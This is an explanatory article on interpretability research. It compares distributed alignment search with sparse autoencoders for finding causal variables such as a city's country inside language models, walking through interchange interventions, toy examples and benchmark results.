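# Why supervised subspace interventions outperform unsupervised sparse dictionaries

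## Two ways to find a variable inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. Much of the work concerns language models, which are networks that predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Researchers often want to know whether a model computes a particular variable, such as the country a city is in, on the way to its answer, and which part of its internal state holds that variable.

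Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a supervised method for finding a variable inside a language model. It starts from a named quantity and labelled examples, and learns which part of the model's internal state carries that quantity. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are unsupervised. They learn a large dictionary of features from the internal states alone, and researchers then search the dictionary for features that match the quantity. DAS usually performs better than SAEs on the same causal test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, found that DAS was the best method for locating variables and that SAE features were no better than the raw coordinates of the model's state. The gap could be due to how researchers train the dictionaries or to problems with the test, and deciding between these explanations requires a fairly exact understanding of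 what each method does.

### Hidden vectors and causal variables

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called the *hidden vector*, which later layers use to compute their results. In Meta's Llama 2 7B, this vector has 4,096 entries. This literature calls each entry a *neuron*. Most experiments of this kind take their vectors from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

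When a language model processes the prompt "Paris is in the country of", its hidden vectors must contain information that later layers can use to produce "France". Usually, no single neuron stands for the country. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), for example, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own *direction*, or weighted combination of neurons. Both DAS and sparse autoencoders therefore look for directions.

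A causal variable is a quantity in a small program proposed as an account of how the model solves a task. For questions about cities, Mueller and colleagues use a program that looks up the city's country, continent and language, then outputs the one the prompt asks for. Their program for multiple-choice questions finds the position of the right option, then looks up the letter printed there. For two-digit addition, the variable of interest is the carried 1. These programs are all hypotheses, and the network may not work this way.

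### Interchange interventions

To test such a hypothesis, researchers use an interchange intervention, which swaps part of the model's state. They run the model on a *source* input, say "Tokyo is a large city", and record the features that supposedly encode the country. Then they run it on a *base* input, "Paris is in the country of", but overwrite those features with the values recorded for Tokyo and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the features do encode the country, the output should change from "France" to "Japan". The advantage over adding noise or setting features to zero is that each swapped feature takes a value the model produces on some input.

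Getting "Japan" is only half of the test, because replacing the entire hidden vector would also do it. So researchers repeat the swap on a prompt that asks for something else. With Tokyo's country features in place, "Paris is in the continent of" should still produce "Europe". Researchers deliberately test for this fictional combination, a city in both Japan and Europe, because only features that carry the country separately from the continent can produce it. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a large set of such questions about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations.

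The expected answer, or *counterfactual label*, is the answer the proposed account gives after the same swap. Different accounts can give different labels for the same pair of inputs. For example, the base question might have options A, B, C and D, with D correct, and the source question might have options Q, R, S and T, with R correct. If the swapped features encode the position of the right answer, the model should output B, because R is second in the source question and B is second in the base question. If they encode the answer's letter, the model should output R.

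Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that come out as the account predicts. For a variable X, a set of features F and N pairs of inputs,

accuracy = (1/N) · Σ [ model(base, F ← F(source)) = account(base, X ← X(source)) ]

where the sum runs over the pairs, the arrow means "set to the value it takes on the source input", and the bracket counts 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they do not. Mueller and colleagues first discard every example on which the unmodified model gives a wrong answer for either input, so the score concerns how the model succeeds and leaves its mistakes alone.

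Huang and colleagues report separately how often the swap changes the target attribute and how often it leaves the other attributes alone. Their disentangle score is the average of the two. A score of 50% can mean very little. When the two inputs differ in the target attribute, swapping nothing scores 50%, because it never changes the target but always leaves the other attributes intact.

### Distributed alignment search

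Before DAS, researchers tested hypotheses by searching over groups of neurons. That search is slow, and it assumes that no two variables share a neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with gradient descent over rotations of the hidden vector.

1. Choose a layer and a token position, which fixes a hidden vector with d coordinates, and choose a width k. Start from a random orthogonal d × d matrix R. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix turns the coordinate axes without stretching anything, and multiplying by the transpose Rᵀ turns them back exactly.
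2. Run the model on the base input to get the vector h and on the source input to get the vector s. Compute Rh and Rs.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of Rh with the first k coordinates of Rs.
4. Multiply the result by Rᵀ, put it back into the model in place of h, and run the remaining layers.
5. Compute the cross-entropy between the model's output and the counterfactual label, which for a single correct token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Pass the gradient back through the later layers to R, adjust R, and go on to the next pair.

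Training changes only R, which determines the k directions used in the swap, and leaves the language model's weights fixed. These directions are arbitrary at first, and training adjusts them until swapping the coordinates along them best produces the labelled answers.

Steps 2 to 4 come down to one line. Writing Rₖ for the first k rows of R, the vector that goes back into the model is

h′ = h + RₖᵀRₖ(s − h)

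so DAS takes the difference between Tokyo's vector and Paris's vector, keeps the part of it that lies in the chosen subspace, and adds that part to Paris. Everything at right angles to the subspace stays as it was. The other d − k rows of R have no effect, and Mueller and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, save computation by learning only the k that matter. The smallest case is k = 1, a single direction, which *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses to study grammar.

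In standard DAS, the researcher chooses k, the width of the subspace. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that this requires a manual search. Mueller and colleagues used 16 dimensions for the position of a multiple-choice answer, an eighth of the residual stream for each city attribute, and half of it for the answer letter. Laird's tutorial *Distributed Alignment Search* (2024) explains that a later variant, Boundless DAS, learns the width along with the rotation.

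The training pairs matter too. If every pair asks for the attribute under study, the loss rewards changing that attribute but does not penalise changes to others. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed a multi-task version that adds a second loss, averaged over the other attributes, for pairs whose answer should not change. If a subspace encodes both country and continent, this second loss penalises it when an intervention meant to change only the country also changes the continent from "Europe" to "Asia".

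### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder starts from a pile of hidden vectors and no hypothesis. It is a small separate network with two parts. For a hidden vector x, the encoder computes a much longer list of activations f, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + a)

x̂ = Df + c

Here E and D are learned matrices, a and c are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of f is a *latent*. Each latent owns one column of D, its decoder direction, and x̂ is the offset c plus the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation. Training minimises

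||x − x̂||² + λ||f||₁

averaged over the data. The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the activations, which is small when few latents are active, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. The hope behind the second term is that a description with few active parts will have parts that mean something to a person.

Sparse dictionaries are trained at a large scale. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on the hidden vectors of GPT-4.

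Gao and colleagues also changed how the dictionary is made sparse. The ||f||₁ penalty grows with each activation, so it pushes all of them down, including those of latents that should be active. Their top-k autoencoder instead keeps the k largest activations, sets the rest to zero and trains on the reconstruction term alone. (Here k is the number of active latents, not the width of a DAS subspace.) This design gave better reconstructions than the standard autoencoder at the same sparsity. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents stopped activating altogether during training. With countermeasures, the figure was 7% in their largest autoencoder.

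Neither version's loss includes the language model's output. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage because it let them use a feature's effect on the model's predictions as an independent check after training.

### Choosing latents with a learned mask

A trained dictionary comes without names. To run an interchange intervention for "country", someone has to decide which of its many thousands of latents to swap. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the latents and kept those with large weights. Later comparisons mostly use a learned mask, which picks latents by their effect on the output. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, give each latent one trainable number, collect these in a list m, and blend the base and source activations:

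f′ = (1 − σ(m/T)) ⊙ f(h) + σ(m/T) ⊙ f(s)

The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A latent takes its value from Tokyo when its σ is near 1 and keeps its value from Paris when its σ is near 0. The temperature T falls during training, from 10 to 0.1 in the experiments, which turns a blend into a yes-or-no choice. With m held at 0.5, σ rises from 0.51, almost an even mixture, to 0.99. Training uses the same loss as DAS, cross-entropy against the counterfactual label, but updates m while the dictionary and the language model stay fixed.

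The same mask can also select neurons or principal components (the orthogonal directions along which the hidden vectors vary most), so dictionary latents can be compared with either using the same selection procedure. If masked latents score no better than masked neurons, the result must be due to the features themselves or to losses in encoding and decoding them.

### What the dictionary leaves out

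The rotation in DAS loses no information, since Rᵀ undoes R. A dictionary leaves a reconstruction error e = h − x̂, the part of the hidden vector that the latents fail to rebuild. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that this error was 1 to 15% of the variance in the autoencoders trained for a small model. There are two ways to handle e when swapping latents.

The first option is to discard the reconstruction error. The decoder turns the edited activations into a vector, h′ = Df′ + c, which replaces the original. Huang and colleagues did this, but warned that the larger the reconstruction loss, the less faithful the method is to the model under study. Anything the dictionary missed is lost, so the model may fail even before any latents are swapped. Chaudhary and Geiger checked for this by replacing hidden vectors in an early layer of GPT-2 small with their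 unedited reconstructions. The model still answered about 95% of the city questions with one public dictionary, but only about half with another.

The second option is to keep the error from the base input and add it back:

h′ = Df′ + c + e = h + D(f′ − f(h))

With no latents selected, this returns h exactly, so any change in the output comes from the swap. Mueller and colleagues keep the error, and so does *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026). Much like the one-line version of DAS, this form of the operation adds a correction to the base vector. DAS learns directions for building that correction, while a masked dictionary has to build it from existing columns of D.

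Keeping the error can also weaken the swap. If e contains some of the information that Paris is in France, that information stays in place and works against the change to Japan. The evidence for this is modest. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, normally adds the error back but omits it for the RAVEL questions, because keeping it lowered the rate at which swaps changed the target attribute and often reduced the disentangle score by about 0.02. Scores from studies that treat the error differently are therefore not quite comparable, although a difference of 0.02 is small.

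### A two-neuron example

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the value of rotation with a tiny network whose weights rotate two true-or-false inputs by 20 degrees before combining them. The network gives the correct output for every ordinary input. Replacing one neuron's value with its value from another input gives the wrong result, but rotating the axes back and then replacing one coordinate gives the right one. The same is true of a language model's representations of cities.

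Imagine a model whose hidden vector has two neurons. Let u be +1 for France and −1 for Japan, and let v be +1 for Europe and −1 for Asia. The model stores them mixed:

neuron 1 = 0.6u + 0.8v

neuron 2 = −0.8u + 0.6v

Paris, with u = v = 1, becomes (1.4, −0.2), and Tokyo becomes (−1.4, 0.2). To answer a question about the country, the later layers compute 0.6 × neuron 1 − 0.8 × neuron 2, which recovers u. They output "France" if the result is positive and "Japan" if it is negative. For the continent, they compute 0.8 × neuron 1 + 0.6 × neuron 2, which recovers v. The intervention should change Paris's country to Tokyo's without changing its continent.

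| Part of Paris replaced by Tokyo's | Neurons after the swap | Country | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1.4, −0.2) | +1.00, France | +1.00, Europe |
| Neuron 1 | (−1.4, −0.2) | −0.68, Japan | −1.24, Asia |
| Neuron 2 | (1.4, 0.2) | +0.68, France | +1.24, Europe |
| Both neurons | (−1.4, 0.2) | −1.00, Japan | −1.00, Asia |
| First rotated coordinate | (0.2, 1.4) | −1.00, Japan | +1.00, Europe |

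Neuron 1 carries enough of both variables to flip both answers, and neuron 2 carries too little of both to flip either answer. Since these are the only neurons, no mask over neurons can succeed. The rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) works. It turns Paris into (1, 1) and Tokyo into (−1, −1). Replacing Paris's first coordinate with Tokyo's gives (−1, 1), and rotating back gives (0.2, 1.4). This vector belongs to neither city, but it produces the intended pair of answers.

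With k = 1, DAS would look for this direction by rotating a single vector in the plane until the model gave the labelled answers. For this pair of cities, every direction within 22.5 degrees of the right one is equally accurate, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest.

Whether a masked dictionary passes depends on which latents it contains. Suppose it has one latent each for France, Japan, Europe and Asia, with directions (0.6, −0.8), (−0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6). A mask that selects the first two switches France off and Japan on, and the result is again (0.2, 1.4). A dictionary with one latent for Paris and one for Tokyo also rebuilds both vectors perfectly, but no mask can make it change the country and keep the continent. Swapping both latents turns Paris into Tokyo, and swapping only one leaves (0, 0), which encodes neither a country nor a continent.

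### Where labels enter

The two methods differ more in when they use labels than in how much they use them. DAS uses counterfactual labels to learn the features themselves, so it builds and selects its k directions for a variable in a single step. A masked dictionary is built without labels, which are used only afterwards to choose which latents to swap, when the latents' directions are already fixed. Masked neurons and masked principal components use labels at the same stage as masked latents. None of these methods is fully unsupervised, although papers commonly describe the dictionary method that way.

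Marks and colleagues argue for using dictionaries despite the handicap of training without supervision, because supervised methods need a hypothesis in advance and so are poorly suited to discovering mechanisms nobody anticipated. A researcher with a DAS subspace for "country" has to train a new one for "language", whereas a trained dictionary can be used to study both, as well as variables nobody has thought of yet.

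Chaudhary and Geiger treat DAS as a *skyline*, a measure of what is attainable, rather than as an equal competitor. When DAS succeeds, it has found a linear subspace where the intervention works, and they point out that a dictionary whose latents spanned that subspace could match its score. Sparse autoencoders also build their reconstructions from linear directions, so their form doesn't rule this out.

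## How large the gap is and where it disappears

In MIB, the broadest benchmark to compare the two methods, DAS beats masked SAE latents by 8 to 11 percentage points on facts about cities and by 19 to 26 points on the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Its lead on the letter of that answer shrinks to 7 points in one model and 1 in another when each method uses its best layer, and copying the entire hidden vector does at least as well as DAS on this task. Of two smaller, earlier studies, one on Llama 2 7B found a gap about the same size as MIB's on city facts, and one on GPT-2 small found a gap of 21 to 26 points even for the best dictionary.

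### Changing one attribute and keeping the rest

Huang and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison in 2024, on Llama 2 7B. RAVEL covers 6,828 entities, and they kept the 2,800 the model was most accurate on, so it answered 94 to 97% of the remaining questions correctly. Each intervention replaced features of the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. They call the two halves of the disentangle score *cause* (how often the target attribute changes) and *isolation* (how often the others stay the same).

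Two test splits measured generalisation. The first used new entities, so a "country" feature learned from some cities had to work on others. The second kept the same entities but used new prompt templates.

| Features swapped | All types, new entities | All types, new prompts | New cities: cause | New cities: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
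| Masked neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

An intervention with no effect scores about 50 here, so the SAE latents did slightly worse than doing nothing. The two city columns help show why. When the target was a city's language, the chosen latents changed the answer in only 5% of cases, against 74% for DAS. When the target was its country, they changed the answer in 70% of cases but left the other attributes alone only 40% of the time. DAS usually changed the target, but it also changed other attributes about half the time. Only multi-task DAS, whose loss penalises such side effects, scored respectably on both changing the target and preserving the other attributes.

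No method scored close to 100, and the model itself is probably part of the reason. All five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. Llama 2 may store each of these pairs together, in which case no choice of features would separate them.

Supervision helped most where the same values recurred often, and the gap nearly disappears for verbs. RAVEL covers the past tense, definition, pronunciation and third-person singular of 986 verbs. Almost every verb has its own value for these attributes, whereas thousands of cities share six continents. A subspace learned from some verbs therefore has to represent values that were not in its training data. On new verbs, the SAE latents scored 48.1, DAS 51.8 and multi-task DAS 49.5. Multi-task DAS changed the target in only 9% of cases.

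The dictionaries were weak, so the 8 to 11 points between DAS and the latents don't measure the loss from learning features without labels. Huang and colleagues trained 16,384 latents on about 100,000 examples per entity type, or roughly six examples per latent. They chose the latents with a classifier instead of a learned mask, so nothing in the dictionary method depended on how a swap affects the output. They also discarded the reconstruction error.

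### The same mask for every kind of feature

Chaudhary and Geiger removed two of these handicaps. They took four public dictionaries for GPT-2 small, trained by other groups on far more text, and used a learned mask to select latents and, separately, neurons. The task was to change a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse.

GPT-2 small performs poorly on geography, so each prompt began with five solved examples. Only 40 cities had single-token names and a country and continent that the model could give correctly. Pairing each city with all 40 gives 1,600 interventions on the country and 1,600 on the continent, 3,200 in all. To give the dictionaries their best chance, Chaudhary and Geiger split these at random into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. This split is *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that the test pairs come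 from the same pool as the training pairs and involve the same cities.

| Features swapped | Layer 1: country, continent | Layer 5: country, continent |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94, 96 | 94, 96 |
| Masked neurons | 71, 72 | 73, 72 |
| OpenAI dictionary (top-k) | 73, 73 | 70, 70 |
| Bloom dictionary (standard) | 43, 45 | 64, 62 |

The entries are disentangle scores for interventions on each attribute. Two further dictionaries, trained partly on the model's output, also fell below the neurons.

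At layer 1, reconstruction damage explains much of the Bloom dictionary's result but little of the OpenAI dictionary's. The OpenAI dictionary preserved nearly all of the model's answers there and still scored 21 to 23 points below DAS.

A score in the low 70s is also weak evidence that a method has separated country from continent. When the target was the country, the mask at layer 1 swapped 89% of the neurons, and the country was right 96% of the time but the continent only 46%. When the target was the continent, the mask swapped 12% of the neurons, and the country was right 97% of the time and the continent 48%. If nearly half of the city pairs share a continent, swapping every neuron when the target is the country and none when it is the continent would give about the same numbers. The OpenAI latents show the same pattern for country swaps, with the country right 95% of the time and the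 continent 51%. So neither the neurons nor the best dictionary seem to have separated the two attributes much, whereas DAS scored above 90% on both.

The i.i.d. split helps DAS too, since the same 40 cities appear in training and testing. DAS scored 62 and multi-task DAS 73 on RAVEL's new cities, in a larger model and with six attributes to separate. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but DAS would probably score below 95% on unfamiliar cities.

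### More models and more variables

MIB put the comparison on a common footing. Mueller and colleagues used four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. They tested a model on a task only if it answered at least 75% of the questions correctly. The tasks are:

- **City attributes**, a part of RAVEL limited to country, continent and language, with 100,000 training examples.
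- **Simple multiple choice**, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" with four options. It has 110 training examples and 50 in each test set.
- **ARC**, grade-school science questions in the same four-option format, split into an easy set (2,251 training examples) and a challenge set (1,119).
- **Arithmetic** with numbers of up to two digits.
- **Indirect object identification**, in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name.

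They compared five ways of choosing what to swap: a DAS subspace, the entire vector, and learned masks over neurons, principal components and SAE latents. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists the resulting interchange accuracies beside later entries. The accuracies for Gemma-2 below are averages over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Features swapped | Continent | Country | Language | Answer position | Answer letter |
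|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 77 (93) | 95 (97) |
| Masked neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 63 (84) | 84 (99) |
| Masked principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 52 (81) | 57 (96) |
| Masked SAE latents | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 51 (65) | 73 (90) |
| Whole vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 44 (77) | 61 (100) |

The results for city attributes are nearly the same in Llama-3.1. Across both models, DAS leads the latents by 8 to 11 points in the layer averages, and the neurons lead the latents by 1 to 4. Most of DAS's lead over the dictionaries is therefore a lead over every set of ready-made features. The failure specific to the dictionaries is that they don't improve on the neurons, even though they were designed to.

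The methods differ most on answer position. In Llama-3.1, the layer averages were 77 for DAS, 66 for masked neurons, 58 for masked latents and 46 for the whole vector. With 50 questions in a test set, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 7 points, or somewhat less after averaging over several kinds of source input. A lead of 19 or 26 points is much larger than that error, but the difference between latents and principal components in Gemma-2's layer average (51 against 52) is too small to distinguish from noise.

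The best layer is a fairer test than the layer average of whether a kind of feature can carry a variable at all. A variable may reach the last token only in the middle of the network, and the average then includes layers where there was nothing to find. Judged by the best layer, the latents do worse on answer position than the average suggests. They reach 65 in Gemma-2, while copying the whole vector reaches 77.

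This is odd, because a mask is free to select every latent. Doing so would produce

h′ = h + D(f(s) − f(h)) = ŝ + e

where ŝ is the dictionary's reconstruction of the source vector s, and e is the reconstruction error kept from the base. If the dictionary rebuilt everything that matters, this would work as well as copying s itself. So either the reconstruction error contains information about the position, or training on 110 examples failed to find a good mask. The scores alone can't settle which, and both may be true.

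### Where the whole vector is enough

For the answer letter, the whole vector reached 100% at its best layer in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 and 99% in Qwen-2.5. DAS reached 97%, 100% and 95%, respectively. The earlier example shows the reason most clearly. Its base question has options A to D, and its source question has options Q to T, with R as the correct answer.

Late in the network, the hidden vector at the last token serves only to determine the next token. Replacing it with the vector from the source question makes the model output R, which is also the counterfactual label for the letter variable. At the final layer, the output must match the label because it depends only on that vector, and Mueller and colleagues had already removed the questions that the model got wrong.

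In the notation of DAS, the variable fills the space. Setting k = d makes RₖᵀRₖ the identity matrix, so that

h′ = h + (s − h) = s

and the rotation makes no difference. There is nothing else in the vector that the intervention needs to protect. At such a layer, a featurizer (any mapping from the hidden vector to features, such as a rotation or a dictionary) can only match the plain copy or do harm. The latents lost 10 points against it in Gemma-2 and 1 in Llama-3.1.

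Position is harder because copying the last vector at the end of the network still produces R, but the right answer is now B, the second option in the base question. The swap has to happen earlier, when the vector contains the position but the model has not yet retrieved the letter printed there. In Qwen-2.5, this works almost perfectly at one layer, where the whole vector scored 99%. Masked neurons also scored 99%, and masked principal components and DAS scored 100% at their own best layers. MIB has no dictionary score for Qwen-2.5. In Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, the whole vector reached only 77% and 68%, against 93% and 91% for DAS, so in those models the position seems to share its vector with other information that affects the answer.

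The attributes of a city always share a vector. The vector for "Paris" has to supply the country, the continent and the language, depending on what the prompt goes on to ask, so copying the whole vector changes all three. Copying it never scored above 62% on city attributes. A large gap between DAS and other features thus requires a variable that shares its vector with something the test requires to stay unchanged. It also requires at least one method to succeed, and neither did on the carried 1 in Gemma-2, where DAS averaged 31% and the latents 32%.

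### When a part scores higher than the whole

For the answer letter, DAS averaged 95% across layers in Gemma-2, while copying the whole vector averaged 61%. In Qwen-2.5 the averages were 86% and 35%. This is puzzling because it means that at many layers, copying part of the source vector worked better than copying all of it.

An innocent explanation is that the rest of the vector carries unrelated information from the source question, which gets in the way. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that the training objective can produce the same result. Let z be the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer, let w be the gradient of z with respect to the hidden vector, and split the difference s − h into a part p inside the chosen subspace and a remainder r at right angles to it. To first order, the effect of copying the whole vector is

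w·(s − h) = w·p + w·r

The subspace has a larger effect than the whole vector exactly when w·r is negative, meaning the remainder pushes the answer back towards the base. For example, if the whole vector moves the log odds by 4 and the remainder moves them by −8, the subspace moves them by 12. Greater confidence in the target answer always lowers the cross-entropy loss, so training favours such subspaces whether or not they isolate the variable better.

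Their measurements suggest that this happens often. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping a single DAS direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. In tests on fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the cross-entropy loss with a squared error whose target was the effect of replacing the whole input.

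Interchange accuracy only partly reflects this, since pushing an already correct answer further doesn't raise the score. But where copying the whole vector moves the answer too little, an exaggerated push can turn a failure into a success. So DAS's lead over whole-vector copying on the answer letter is weak evidence that DAS found the letter's representation. Its lead on city attributes is more convincing, because copying the whole vector must fail the questions whose answers should stay the same. Masks over neurons and masks over latents also train on cross-entropy, so this problem affects the comparison between them less.

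### Newer results on the same tests

BlackboxNLP, an interpretability workshop, invited new entries to MIB for its 2025 shared task. One team entered the causal-variable track, with two non-linear extensions of DAS, and nobody entered a new dictionary. The leaderboard stayed open, and several 2026 papers have used the benchmark's tasks.

*PLOT* (2026) reran the multiple-choice task on Gemma-2. Averaged over answer position and answer letter, masked SAE latents scored 75.6% and masked principal components 85.7%. MIB's best-layer scores, averaged the same way, are 77.5% and 88.5%, so MIB's result held up well. The rerun makes the dictionaries look worse than MIB's layer averages do. In those averages, the latents beat the principal components on the answer letter by 16 points.

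Two other papers help narrow down the cause of the gap. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) trained subspaces without counterfactual labels. The researcher lists the possible answers, such as the four option letters in order, and writes a rule for how a swap should change the answer. Training then pairs prompts at random and takes its targets from the unmodified model. Suppose the unmodified model, choosing among the four letters of the source question, gives the second a probability of 82%. After the swap, the model should give 82% to the second letter of the base question, even if it answered the source question incorrectly.

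On MIB, this method performed on par with DAS with the same amount of data and training. It still requires some knowledge of the task (for addition, working out the sum with and without the carried 1). But if a subspace does equally well without curated correct answers, they can't explain DAS's advantage. Both methods learn their directions from how swaps change the model's output, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder is trained without that information.

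*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) learns features without using labels or output effects. It uses a mixture of factor analyzers, which divides the space of hidden vectors into up to 32,000 regions and describes each by a centre and ten directions of variation. The mixture was fitted to 100 million vectors from Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 by maximising the probability of the data. On MIB it outperformed large sparse autoencoders, beat masked neurons on 5 of 8 tasks, and was often competitive with DAS. This is a single paper, and "often competitive" does not mean equal, but it is the best evidence so far that unsupervised features can get much closer to DAS than SAE latents do. It is also evidence against explaining the gap by the lack of labels alone.

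### Small models and ready-made dictionaries

The largest model in any of these comparisons between DAS and sparse dictionaries has 8 billion parameters. Leading models in late 2026 are far more capable, and it isn't clear whether the gap would be larger or smaller in them. A larger model has more room to keep variables apart, which could make interventions on neurons and latents work better. But it also stores more facts about each entity, so it has more attributes to keep apart.

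The choice of dictionary may matter as much as the choice of model. In GPT-2 small, the OpenAI dictionary beat the Bloom dictionary by 28 to 30 points at layer 1 and by 6 to 8 at layer 5. Chaudhary and Geiger noted that the ranking seemed to follow general improvements in dictionary design, though four dictionaries are too few to establish a trend. MIB also applied ready-made dictionaries, trained on general text, to questions about box colours, whereas DAS is trained anew for every variable and layer. Atticus Geiger, who led the development of DAS, also co-authored RAVEL, the GPT-2 study and MIB. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it does mean that DAS had expert users.

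Researchers have also done little to measure how much the scores vary between training runs. Huang and colleagues tuned each method on validation data but reported a single run. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives a rough idea of the variation for dictionaries. It trained sparse autoencoders from five random seeds on layer 12 of Gemma-2, and one configuration averaged a disentangle score of 71.7% on SAEBench's version of RAVEL, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. SAEBench prepares and scores the questions differently, so the 71.7% can't be used to predict how these dictionaries would score on MIB. If the variation is similar there, though, another seed could reverse a lead of 1 or 2 points for neurons over latents, but not a lead of 8 points for DAS.

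Most of the tests also cover only one token at a time. Huang and colleagues swapped features only at the last token of an entity's name, and expected the best methods to use other tokens as well. In GPT-2 small, even DAS scored lower after layer 7, because by then the model was moving information about the city to other positions.

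## The case that reconstruction is the wrong training objective

One explanation for the gap between DAS and sparse autoencoders is that reconstructing hidden vectors is the wrong training objective. A dictionary can reconstruct a vector well and still leave out a small component that determines the answer. It can also reconstruct the whole vector but divide it into parts that match no causal variable, because many dictionaries fit the same vectors. There is evidence for both problems, but lost information can't be the whole explanation.

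### Variance and effect

Suppose a model's hidden vector is

x = 10·a·u + 1·b·v

where a and b are independent variables, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and u and v are orthogonal unit vectors. The variance is 100 along u and 1 along v. A dictionary that rebuilds a perfectly and drops b has a mean squared error of 1, which is 1/101 of the total variance. By the usual standards this is an excellent reconstruction, at the good end of the 1 to 15% that Marks and colleagues reported for their autoencoders.

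Suppose the later layers compute v·x and answer "yes" if the result is positive and "no" if it is negative, so the answer depends only on b. If a base input has a = b = 1 and a source input has a = b = −1, swapping b should change the answer from "yes" to "no".

| What the intervention swaps | Vector after the swap | v·x | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10u + v | +1 | yes |
| All latents, keeping the base's error | −10u + v | +1 | yes |
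| All latents, discarding the error | −10u | 0 | undecided |
| The direction v | 10u − v | −1 | no |

The second row follows from the formula for a swap that keeps the reconstruction error, h′ = h + D(f(s) − f(h)). Every decoder direction in this dictionary lies along u, so the added term has no component along v, whichever latents the mask selects. The base's value of b is in the reconstruction error, which the procedure adds back. Every swap that should change b therefore fails, and neither a better mask nor more labels for training it would help.

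More generally, let δ = x̂ − x be the reconstruction error, and let w be the gradient of the log odds of an answer with respect to the hidden vector x. Autoencoder training minimises the average of ||δ||², which penalises errors of the same length equally, whatever their direction. To first order, the error changes the log odds by w·δ, so only the component of δ along w matters. The gradient need not point along a direction of high variance, because later layers can multiply a small component by a large weight. This reasoning also motivates proposals to train dictionaries on the model's output or on contrasting pairs of inputs.

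The sparsity penalty makes it more likely that a dictionary drops the small component. Suppose the dictionary does have latents along u, −u, v and −v. For a component of size c, the best activation f minimises

(c − f)² + λf

which gives f = c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. At λ = 2, the activation for a falls from 10 to 9, while the activation for b falls from 1 to 0. A top-k autoencoder that can activate only one of these latents would also keep a. In both designs the choice depends on the size of the component and not on what the model does with it.

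Small components are harder for DAS too. If its learned direction tilts from v towards u, the swap also transfers part of the large difference in a, and some pairs give the wrong answer once the tilt exceeds about 2.9 degrees. But wrong answers raise the DAS loss, so training corrects the tilt, whereas dropping b barely raises the autoencoder's loss.

This argument applies only to dictionaries that reconstruct imperfectly, which includes every dictionary in the comparisons so far. The effect of the error, |w·δ|, can't exceed ||w||·||δ||, so it vanishes as the error goes to zero.

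In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found a similar failure in GPT-2 small. They used the sentences about Mary and John going to the store, in which the relevant attributes are the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. Some parts of the model carry two or three of these attributes at once. Sparse autoencoders trained on such sentences tended to learn only the attribute with the larger magnitude, even when the difference was slight. Makelov and colleagues call this *feature occlusion* and reproduced it in toy models.

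Dictionaries built from labels for the three attributes gave better control over the model's answers than the sparse autoencoders did. Part of that advantage may come from how the test chose latents. It picked the ones that brought the edited vector closest to a target vector, so it also favoured large components over influential ones.

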